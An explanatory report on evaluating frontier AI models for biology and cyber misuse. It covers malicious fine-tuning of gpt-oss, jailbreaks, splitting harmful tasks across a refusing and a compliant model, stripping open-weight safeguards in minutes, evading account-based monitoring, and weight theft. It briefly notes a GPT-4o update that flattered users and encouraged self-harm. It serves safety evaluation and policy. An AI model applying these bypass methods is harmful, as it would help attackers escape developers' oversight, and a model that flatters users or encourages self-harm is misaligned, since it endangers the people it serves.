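Suppose a single attempt has a 5% chance of success. Reaching a 75% chance of at least one success takes 28 attempts if they are independent (*α* = 1), but 731 if *α* = 0.5.

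For gpt-oss on professional challenges, the researchers estimated that reaching 75% would take 367 attempts. This number is rough because it depends on the fitted curve still holding, but it helps distinguish between kinds of attack. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computers can tolerate hundreds of failures, but someone breaking into a live network would risk detection with each one.

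### Reasons the true worst case could be higher

Wallace and colleagues call their results worst-case estimates, but most of the limitations they list suggest that a capable attacker could do better.

The training data was small and patchy. For example, it had many cryptography puzzles but no real zero-days, which are software flaws that nobody has yet discovered or fixed. The model also had fairly simple tools. Other researchers have improved results with systems that track progress on a long task and hand parts of it to separate agents. Such a system might have helped with the poor time management that held gpt-oss back in cybersecurity.

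Some of the scores also have margins of error several percentage points wide, so small differences between models may be due to chance. And the scores leave out things that would matter to an attacker, such as how easy a model is to retrain or how often it invents facts.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to check its method before the release. One of them, the independent AI evaluation group METR (2025), published an account of its review in October 2025.

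The review was narrow. METR examined an early draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on o4-mini. OpenAI wanted recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not consider whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI did not ask about attackers with more resources than it had assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the result for others to build on.

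METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. METR reports that OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, but METR's own table adds up to eight.

OpenAI changed the experiment in response to some of the advice. An earlier version of the published-protocol test had overestimated how well models did, so OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. It also added training material closer to that test and reported results for the model with only its refusals removed. Those results make it much easier for readers to tell whether a change in performance came from removing refusals or from new skill.

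METR considers five of its six urgent recommendations implemented. The sixth asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and METR considers it only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, considering test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them or its reasons for choosing them.

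This gap affects how much readers can rely on the main conclusion. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the tests, concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High even after malicious fine-tuning. Outsiders can check the scores and compare them with o3's, but they can't check how close either model came to the threshold.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss may have been only slightly below the High threshold. METR describes o3 as close to High and notes that it beat the expert level on three of four biology tests, all but the published-protocol test. OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology only weeks before it released gpt-oss. In SecureBio's tests, the retrained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, so a moderately better attack might have brought it to High. In cybersecurity, o3 was well below High, so there was more room for error.

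METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the published study and an earlier draft.

SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang also reviewed the method. Together with METR they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked highly urgent. OpenAI declined to apply better agent tools across all its tests because it expected little further gain. It also rejected a recommendation to drop the published-protocol test from its criteria, arguing that no other test gave the same information.

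### When other models might gain more

Wallace and colleagues attribute the small gain in cybersecurity to how OpenAI had built gpt-oss. An attacker has less room to improve a model that its developer has already trained thoroughly to use tools and work through long tasks than one without that training.

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports larger gains from training than the gpt-oss experiment. Researchers trained three Qwen3 models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on successful solutions to hacking challenges, and the trained models outperformed the originals. These models were much smaller than gpt-oss, so their earlier training may not be the only reason they gained more.

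The explanation could also fail for a stronger model. Hacking practice did little for gpt-oss partly because its poor general skills kept it from using what it knew. A lack of specialist knowledge is more likely to limit a model that manages its time and tools well, so training in that knowledge could help it more.

General models soon surpassed the 2025 results. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, which the company placed at Critical in September 2026, needs no step-by-step human direction to discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks.

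### What OpenAI's own hacking models show

OpenAI has since trained several models specifically for cybersecurity and offers them to vetted defenders. It built each one on a general model, so comparing the two gives some idea of what specialist training adds. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) and Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* give scores for one pair, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) for another:

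| Models | Test | General model | Cybersecurity model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber | CyberGym: reproducing known software flaws | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber | ExploitGym: turning known flaws into working attacks | 25.95% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber | SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber | Finding flaws in web applications | 32% | 40.3% |
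| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber | RemoteExploitBench | Refused every task | 95% |

The last row doesn't measure skill, because Astra attempted none of the tasks, even under the looser Daybreak Blue configuration. Refusals may also account for part of the difference in the other rows, since OpenAI trains its cybersecurity models to be more permissive as well as more capable.

The best evidence of added skill comes from tasks that the general model, Astra, didn't refuse. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Cyber outperformed Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those Astra attempted, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Fewer refusals can't explain the improvement on those tasks, so the training must also have added skill.

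The results for GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model in between, were mixed. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it came from. The specialised model did better on ExploitGym and at finding unknown flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on a test that included writing up the flaws it found, which OpenAI attributes to its sometimes shorter and less detailed reports.

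On a harder test, which asked for a complete attack on the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, GPT-5.6 Sol did best within the standard limit of 300 steps. Its lead over GPT-5.6-Cyber shrank when both models had 600 steps. OpenAI rated both models High, which is below Critical. The training had a far larger effect on refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of advanced hacking requests, while Sol completed 2.0% under Daybreak Blue.

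These models show that specialist training can improve hacking ability even after extensive general training, though the amount varies from task to task. The attacker in the gpt-oss study might not achieve as much, because OpenAI has more computing power and expertise, and probably far better data. Comparing scores from different months can also be misleading, because OpenAI changed how it runs ExploitGym between GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber.

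### Evidence beyond OpenAI's models

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) further trained an open-weight model that had already lost its refusals. In chemistry, this closed about 40% of the gap between that model and a stronger, unrestricted one. A helpful-only test of the weaker model would have missed that gain.

In biology, newer general models have improved without anyone training them for misuse. SecureBio gave gpt-oss four tests, including its World-Class Biology test, which covers knowledge that only a few specialists have. DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 59.7% on that test and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its guardrails removed, scored 68.3%. The retrained gpt-oss is therefore a poor guide to what someone could make from a current model, even if specialist training still adds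 as little as it did in 2025.

Evidence on newer open-weight models is scarce because few developers test them thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to such models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four practices, and most met none.

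## Hosted access: the argument that a helpful-only test is enough

The main reason to test the helpful-only version of a hosted model such as GPT-6 Astra, without training it for the dangerous task, is that someone who wants to misuse it usually has only an account. They can send requests and read the answers, but the weights stay on computers they don't control. The attacker in the gpt-oss experiment, by contrast, had a copy of the model and the money to retrain it.

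### What the attacker controls and what the developer keeps

An attacker with only an account can still write prompts and fill them with documents, worked examples and their own expert knowledge. They can connect the model to software tools, repeat a request that fails, open several accounts or take over someone else's. They can also use other models to prepare requests and combine the answers. OpenAI includes much of this in its threat model for Astra's hacking ability, which covers reusable jailbreaks, repeated attempts, work spread across accounts and products, and hijacked accounts of trusted users.

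The developer keeps the weights and handles every request. With Astra, OpenAI uses fast classifiers to pick out conversations about biology or hacking. A second model then checks those conversations and blocks high-risk answers. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors activity inside the model as it answers, and can pause the answer for a check. If an account keeps setting off these systems, OpenAI can restrict it, make the model refuse more of its requests, or ban it.

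Developers can also act after misuse has occurred. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic banned and reported accounts after discovering that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the systems that Claude runs on. A developer in that position can also block a newly discovered jailbreak for all users at once, or withdraw the model.

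### The argument

The core of the reasoning appears in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that contains the High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI aims to approximate everything that the attacker in its threat model could get out of a model. It therefore tests with the most capable settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses, and it adds fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights. Spelled out for a hosted model, the argument has four premises:

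1. The attacker can't change the model's weights.
2. The most that clever requests can achieve is to remove refusals.
3. The tester's tools and prompts are at least as good as the attacker's.
4. The developer won't widen access without a new test.

If all four are true, testing a helpful-only model with good prompts and tools shows roughly the most an attacker could get. Testing a version trained further would measure an ability that no user can reach.

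The conclusion matters most when a model scores below a capability threshold. The developer can argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause severe harm, which Shah and colleagues call an "inability" safety case. This argument doesn't depend on any safeguard working, so the test has to measure that ability accurately. If the helpful-only model is above the threshold, the developer needs safeguards anyway, so a higher score after fine-tuning might not change much.

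### Why the test may overstate the danger

A helpful-only test represents an attacker who has beaten the safeguards for good, but a real attacker has to keep beating them. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated help, tailored to their own problems, at several stages of the work. It therefore worries less about a single answer that gets past one safeguard than about a long series of such answers.

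As an invented example, suppose an attack needs 40 dangerous answers, and each request has a 5% chance of ending in a ban instead of an answer. An attacker with one account has about a 13% chance of getting all 40 (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). An attacker who can open a new account after every ban will eventually get all 40, losing about two accounts on average. Bans stop the second attacker only if the developer can link the accounts or make new ones hard to obtain.

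The size of the overstatement therefore depends on how good the monitoring is, and a capability test doesn't measure that. A developer that wants credit for its monitoring has to test it separately.

### Customer fine-tuning

The premise that attackers can't change the weights is false if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads training examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them and hosts it, so the customer can change the weights without ever holding them.

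The developer keeps some control. It can screen the examples, limit the amount and kind of training, test the new model before the customer uses it, and keep its filters running afterwards. Bowen and colleagues worried that customers could use such a service to undo refusals. That alone doesn't undermine the argument, because a helpful-only test already uses a model without refusals.

The argument fails if customers can add dangerous skills, and screening their training data may not prevent this. Training examples from a vaccine company could look much like those from someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. A screen strict enough to stop the attacker might also turn away many legitimate customers.

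A developer that offers fine-tuning should therefore test what its service makes possible. It can start with the helpful-only model and train it for the dangerous task, using only the methods, data and budget available to a customer. Running the test first without the screening and then with it shows what the training could add and how much of that the screening prevents. A test on the scale of the gpt-oss experiment would probably overstate what most customers could do.

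AI developers can avoid the problem by not offering fine-tuning for their most dangerous models. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, a reference page for software developers, lists fine-tuning as "not supported" for the hacking model GPT-5.6-Cyber.

### Weights on a cloud partner's computers

A developer may also offer its model through a cloud company, which then holds a copy of the weights on its computers. Customers who use the model this way still only send it requests. To decide whether a helpful-only test is enough, the developer needs to know whether anyone at the cloud company, or any customer renting its machines, could copy or alter the weights.

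If nobody can fine-tune the model that a partner hosts, a helpful-only test is enough to measure capability. This is true even if the partner's filters are weaker than the developer's, because the test is run as if the filters had failed. Weak filters still increase the residual risk, so the developer should test the safeguards on the partner's version as well as its own.

If someone could copy the weights, the developer should add task-specific fine-tuning to its tests, because that person could retrain the model without anyone watching. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists protections for unreleased weights, including encryption in storage and in transit, detailed logs, and a requirement that more than one person approve access. This encryption doesn't protect the weights while the model is running, so the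 developer also has to trust the controls that any partner running the model has over its machines and staff.

The safeguards on a partner's service may also depend on the contract. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) describes an OpenAI programme in which 16 companies, including IBM and CrowdStrike, can use OpenAI's hacking models to test and repair their clients' systems. The clients receive the results but no access to the models. Logging, monitoring and human oversight can differ from job to job. The programme concerns who may use the models, not who stores the weights, but if safeguards in a cloud arrangement varied in the same way, it would need more than one test of residual risk.

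### Stolen weights

A thief who copies the weights escapes the filters, logs and bans, and the developer can't patch or withdraw the stolen copy. The thief can also retrain it. If the weights are stolen, a helpful-only test of the hosted model therefore no longer measures the most an attacker could get.

Security has to stop everyone in the threat model, including the company's own staff, from stealing the weights. It has to start before release, since a thief could take the weights as soon as training has made the model dangerous. And it has to last until the stolen model would offer attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

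A threat model limited to novices doesn't remove the problem, because a more capable thief could pass the model on to them.

Shah and colleagues recommend limiting how many people can access the weights on their own authority, for example by having staff work through restricted interfaces. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra and tightened access to them during development. Such measures help, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they would stop a determined thief. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 policy, objects that nobody can judge a company's security from general principles such as multi-factor authentication. It calls for outside audits, or at least public results from attempts to break in. OpenAI says in its governance framework that independent assessments confirm its controls work, but this statement is less informative than the results would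 be.

The test for the risk of stolen weights is malicious fine-tuning, as in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*. The test budget should match what the likely thief could spend, and a government could spend far more than the seven figures OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. A high score would show how much harm a theft could do, and so how good the security needs to be. It wouldn't necessarily mean the developer should keep the model off the market, because ordinary users still couldn't retrain it. A developer that doesn't expect to keep such thieves out should judge the model much as it would judge an open-weight release.

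### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

The premise that clever requests can only remove refusals is too simple, because a useful document in the prompt or a search tool can help a model answer a question it would otherwise get wrong. The argument holds only if testers treat such help as part of elicitation and provide it themselves.

Attackers can sometimes remove nearly all of a model's refusals. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for testing GPT-5.5. Astra seems harder to break. OpenAI found jailbreaks that got it to give some help with developing attacks, then added protections against them. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that both got Astra to accept forbidden requests and left it able to do the work. A helpful-only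 test may therefore be realistic for one model but overstate the risk from another.

An attacker can also avoid refusals by dividing a harmful task into parts that look innocent. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, study an attacker with two models: a strong one that refuses harmful requests and a weak open-weight one that accepts them. The strong model answers the harmless-looking parts, and the weak one combines the answers. They measure how much the strong model helps as follows:

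misuse uplift = success rate of the attack − success rate of the weak model alone

The researchers needed questions that the weak model couldn't answer alone. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 on biology. Weak models usually got these wrong and safety-trained models refused them, but three strong models that seldom refuse all agreed on the answer. Splitting the task raised GPT-5's score on these questions from about 1% to 51%, while the best ordinary jailbreak in the comparison reached 19%.

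This result suggests that refusals are a weak safeguard, but it doesn't show that a helpful-only test is too weak. Brown and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the three models that seldom refuse had agreed on it, so those models would score close to 100% by definition. The attacker reached about half that score, with a lot of effort. Because of this design, the experiment also couldn't have shown an attacker with two models outperforming a strong helpful-only model.

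That could still happen if the open-weight model contributed something the hosted one lacked. For example, an attacker might train an open model on specialised laboratory data and use the hosted model to plan experiments around its predictions. Testing the hosted model alone would miss what the two could do together.

Testers can cover part of this by giving the helpful-only model other models to use as tools. OpenAI did something similar in its test of how a bacterial virus and its host evolve, where Astra could use specialist biology models from the ESM, Evo and Boltz families. These are general research tools, though, and an attacker could train a model for a more dangerous purpose.

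An attacker might also use a hosted model's answers to train an open-weight model. In Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry experiment, the open-weight model improved but stayed weaker than the unrestricted model, so a helpful-only test of the unrestricted model would have covered what the attacker gained.

Splitting a task across several requests makes residual risk much harder to measure, because a filter that checks one request at a time may not detect anything wrong. Brown and colleagues propose "stateful" defences, which track what each user has asked over time. Their early results are promising, but an attacker could try to evade such a system by switching accounts. OpenAI says it assesses Astra's hacking risk across whole operations and not only single requests, and its monitoring uses more context for users it considers high-risk. Companies that build products on OpenAI's API can label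 requests to show which of their users sent them. Without those labels, it is harder to connect the parts of one person's task.

### Better tools after release

The premise about the tester's tools and prompts is more plausible on the day of the test than a year later. Developers know their models well and can spend heavily on testing. When OpenAI tested whether Astra could break into a widely used browser, it gave the model its highest reasoning setting, web access and up to 64 helper agents, which is more support than most attackers would provide. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

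But OpenAI's security experts were not allowed to give Astra ideas or steer its research. That was reasonable, because the company wanted to know whether the model could work without human guidance, which is part of its Critical threshold for hacking. A skilled attacker, however, would have no reason to withhold guidance. An expert and a model may achieve much more together than the model does alone, and measuring how much they can achieve takes an uplift trial with experts.

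Outsiders also have more time than testers. After a release, many people try the model on different problems and build software around it, and some of that software may work better than anything the developer had. This is one reason OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that although a lower bound can show that a model is dangerous, a developer that wants to release the model without extra safeguards has to show that it isn't. The commentary recommends a safety buffer, an allowance for the points that better tools and prompts might add to the score. Suppose the threshold is 60%, the helpful-only model scores 52%, and better tools could plausibly add 10 points while the model is in use. The developer should then treat the model as having reached the threshold.

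OpenAI's governance framework mentions "appropriate safety margins". As an example, the company says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. It doesn't give the size of a margin or explain how to calculate one, so outsiders can't tell whether its margins are large enough to cover improvements in tools.

With hosted access, the developer can retest an old model with new tools and then add safeguards or withdraw it. According to the same commentary, this makes misuse of hosted models relatively low-stakes, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and the developer can be expected to notice it before anyone causes large-scale harm.

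This argument is more convincing for hacking than for biology. A hacking campaign may leave many victims who notice and report it, while someone developing a pathogen might do nothing visible until its release. Withdrawing a model also doesn't remove the answers users already have. For biological risks, a developer therefore has more reason to use a generous buffer from the start instead of relying on correcting a mistake later.

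### Vetted users and the Daybreak programme

The last premise is that the developer won't widen access without testing again. OpenAI's framework requires new testing for significant changes such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights. That rule may change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August.

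If OpenAI gives the same model to ten times as many people, the model's capabilities don't change, so the helpful-only score remains valid. But there is a greater chance that one of those people is malicious or loses control of an account, so OpenAI would need to reassess its safeguards. It would need a new capability test if users gained new tools, such as laboratory equipment that the model can control, or a new way to train the model.

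Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted cybersecurity workers, widens access in both ways. It has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI compared them in August 2026 using a set of advanced hacking requests:

| Access | Model | What differs from ordinary access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI removes the filters that block hacking requests | 2.0% |
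| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | OpenAI has trained the model to refuse less and to be better at some hacking tasks | 95.0% |

A helpful-only version of Sol is enough to measure capability for Blue. Blue users get the same weights as ordinary users and can only send requests. The test would overstate what they can get, because Sol still refuses almost all of these advanced requests even without the filters.

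The same test would not be enough for Red, because GPT-5.6-Cyber has different weights and some extra skill. OpenAI did the task-specific fine-tuning itself and is offering the result to customers, so it has to test the specialised model, which it did before launch. Red users can't fine-tune that model, so a version with its remaining refusals removed should show roughly the most they could get from it. The model already completes 95% of the requests, so removing those refusals may make little difference.

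Astra's hacking tests used a version between the public one and a helpful-only one. When OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, it noted that the benchmark results it presented came from Daybreak Blue access, not the default set-up. Under Blue, Astra completed 76.9% of a set of tasks that simulate attacks to test a system's defences, compared with 7.4% under ordinary access. Its remaining refusals couldn't have made the rating too low, because Critical is OpenAI's highest level. But if a future model falls just short of a threshold under Blue, OpenAI will need a helpful-only version to find out whether refusals lowered its score.

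Vetting is itself a safeguard, meant to ensure that people with more access won't use it to cause severe harm. OpenAI checks identities, limits what approved users may do, monitors their use and requires legal declarations from them. A trustworthy person can still lose control of an account, so from September 1, 2026, OpenAI required everyone with an individual Daybreak account to use a hardware security key, a physical device that makes it harder for someone else to sign in.

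These checks have to work for a growing number of people. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's full hacking abilities went first to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the model helped defenders without creating too much risk. Two days later, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and other support for people who protect essential services. OpenAI will need to test how well it detects misuse by approved users and by people who have taken over their accounts. A helpful-only test can show how much harm these people could do with the model, but it can't show how soon OpenAI would notice them.

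## Open-weight release: the attacker who can retrain the model, and the risk a release adds

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't see who is retraining the model or stop them. A helpful-only test measures what the model can do at release, but an attacker may have years to improve it.

### What the developer gives up

Releasing a model's weights removes most of the protections that a hosted model has, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The developer can supply filters with the weights, but users can switch them off. The developer also can't see what people ask the model, so it can't ban someone who has spent weeks on a dangerous project or learn from what they tried.

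The developer also can't take back a model after releasing its weights. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI returned to the previous version. OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that a developer can still slow the spread of a dangerous model by halting downloads, or make it obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Neither step affects a copy that an attacker already has.

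Licences that forbid misuse are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

### Removing refusals is cheap, but an attack takes much more

Refusals trained into the weights are the only safeguard that remains after an open-weight release, and they are often weak. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 open and closed models. The most cautious model refused almost all of the dangerous biology questions, but every open-weight model refused fewer than half. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Testing a helpful-only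 version of such a model is nearly the same as testing the released version.

Where refusals are stronger, people can remove them quickly. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Financial Times used free software to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, without specialist hardware. The software's creator said people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers could get past the protections of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested.

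Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the American research organisation RAND, reached a similar conclusion in a study of several open-weight models. She said in an interview that their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial, cheap and within reach of "many capable actors". She didn't name the models or give a cost in the interview.

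Guerra also warns that getting information out of a model is one small step towards a biological attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, then design, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Researchers can't test the whole sequence, so they rely on what she calls "snapshots" of particular steps.

This caution applies equally to helpful-only and fine-tuned models. A high score after fine-tuning shows that a model could help with the tested step, but someone still has to judge how much that step was holding attackers back.

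### Why the hosted-access argument fails

Once the weights are public, the four premises of the argument for a helpful-only test no longer support such a test. The attacker can now change the weights, for example by training the model on new material or through thousands of attempts at a task. It therefore matters much less what the attacker can achieve with clever requests.

The attacker's tools and training methods will also improve after the release. A method invented two years later will work on the old model too, and the developer can't respond by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model.

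Finally, publication gives everyone the widest possible access at once, so there is no later decision for a new test to inform.

For these reasons the UK AI Security Institute calls worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that assessing the worst case for an open-weight model requires looking at the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. It adds that researchers don't yet know how to estimate this worst case rigorously.

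It is still sensible to start with a helpful-only test because it is cheaper. If the helpful-only model is already above the developer's threshold, fine-tuning can only confirm that it is too dangerous to publish. If the model is below the threshold, the developer needs to find out whether training could raise it above the threshold. In the gpt-oss experiment, specialist training added little to the gains from removing refusals and improving web browsing, but OpenAI had to do the training to learn this.

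### Honest users can add dangerous skill

An attacker may not have to do the expensive training, because companies and researchers often publish the open-weight models they have retrained for their own work. An attacker could download a model like the one in METR's example of the biology start-up and remove any remaining refusals in a few minutes.

Özcan and colleagues describe evidence that well-meaning users who retrain a model can also damage its safety training by accident, and that standard tests often miss the damage. This matters less for a capability test, which already assumes that the model won't refuse. The skills that such retraining adds matter more, because a tester who limits the training budget to what a criminal could afford will leave out what a well-funded company might add.

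A developer could test for this by training the model on a large amount of legitimate biology or security work, removing its refusals, and then measuring its dangerous capabilities. The test would need no weapons-related training data. Its budget should reflect what a successful company might spend on a product, which could be well above the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

Nobody but the original developer is likely to do this testing thoroughly. Open-weight models often pass through many hands, sometimes in several countries, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for a dangerous version. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that testing at this scale is especially difficult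 when each test involves retraining, because of the computing power required. The original developer has to test only one model, and can still decide not to publish it.

### How skilled and rich should the imagined attacker be?

The result of a fine-tuning test depends on which attacker the tester simulates. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers often leave this unclear, and proposes that they describe the attacker by six attributes before they start testing. Zhang compares this to medical researchers committing to a plan of analysis before a trial. Describing the attacker first would stop a developer from choosing a weaker one after seeing a worrying score.

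Each attribute affects some part of a fine-tuning test:

| Zhang's attribute | What the tester could vary to represent it |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | The training methods and software |
| Prior domain knowledge | The quality of the specialist training data, and how well someone can check the model's answers |
| Organisational capacity | The number of people working on the project and how they divide the work |
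| Operational infrastructure | The computers, laboratories and other facilities available |
| Financial capacity | The budget for computing, data and failed experiments |
| Time horizon | The number of months the attacker can keep trying |

OpenAI's attacker in the gpt-oss experiment was strong on most of these, which may be reasonable even for a threat model about novices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated attackers.

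But a skilled group can share its altered version with novices, and many people would probably use it, judging by the 13 million downloads of models with their safeguards removed. To assess the risk from novices, a tester should therefore retrain the model as a skilled group would, then measure how much the result helps someone with little knowledge of biology or hacking. An uplift trial would be the most direct way to measure that help.

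Retraining also requires less skill than it used to. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* identifies language models as a way to remove safeguards from specialised biology models. A tester who assumes an attacker can't write training code should check whether the attacker could get an AI agent to write it.

Governments are at the other end of the range. RAND's (2026) announcement of a strategy against AI-enabled biological attacks distinguishes lone individuals from well-funded groups and state programmes. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone individual, but a state is harder to stop and may respond more to higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught. Guerra says that model safeguards alone won't slow down a sophisticated state weapons programme.

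This doesn't mean testers can ignore states. In February 2026, as Zhang recounts, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. But a state that can hire its own biologists and train its own models may gain less from a published model than a small group would. The attacker of most interest for an open-weight release is probably one with enough money and skill to retrain a model but not enough to build an equally good one, which is the attacker OpenAI chose.

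The tester also has to allow for attackers becoming more capable after the release. Suppose the price of a given amount of training halves every year. An attacker with $1 million could then do as much three years after the release as an attacker with $8 million could on the first day. Better methods and data would help the attacker further. A test that matches today's attacker will probably be too weak for a model that stays in circulation for years, unless newer models have made that model irrelevant by then.

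### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Users can remove an open-weight model's filters and refusals, so some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its pre-training data, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Users can't switch this safeguard off, because the model never learned the dangerous knowledge.

A user can still train the model on what the filter removed. Casper and colleagues argue that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make this harder. The useful measure of a filter is therefore how much time, money and data it takes to restore the missing knowledge. A helpful-only test would show that the filtered model lacks that knowledge, but not whether restoring it costs $50 or $5 million.

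The UK AI Security Institute, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that filtering a language model's training data could be more than ten times as effective at resisting adversarial fine-tuning as defences added after training. People can undo those defences in minutes with a few dozen examples.

Retraining that costs ten times as much may still be cheap if the original cost was very small. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) re-examined that research in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Restoring the lost performance of a 6.9-billion-parameter model had taken up to 10,000 training steps, and they estimate that one such run would cost about $50, assuming the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to train a language model.

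Filtering also seems to work better for some subjects than others. In the studies that Casper and colleagues reviewed, removing a whole field of science gave more durable protection than removing a narrow topic. Filters did little to prevent simple tendencies such as toxicity. For hacking, it is unclear whether a developer could remove the knowledge attackers need without removing what defenders need.

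#### Tests on biological models

Developers also filter the training data for specialised biology models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. They usually publish the weights of these models. For example, the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests for how well such filtering holds up. They measure how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence (how severely a virus harms its host). The researchers found that fine-tuning could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases.

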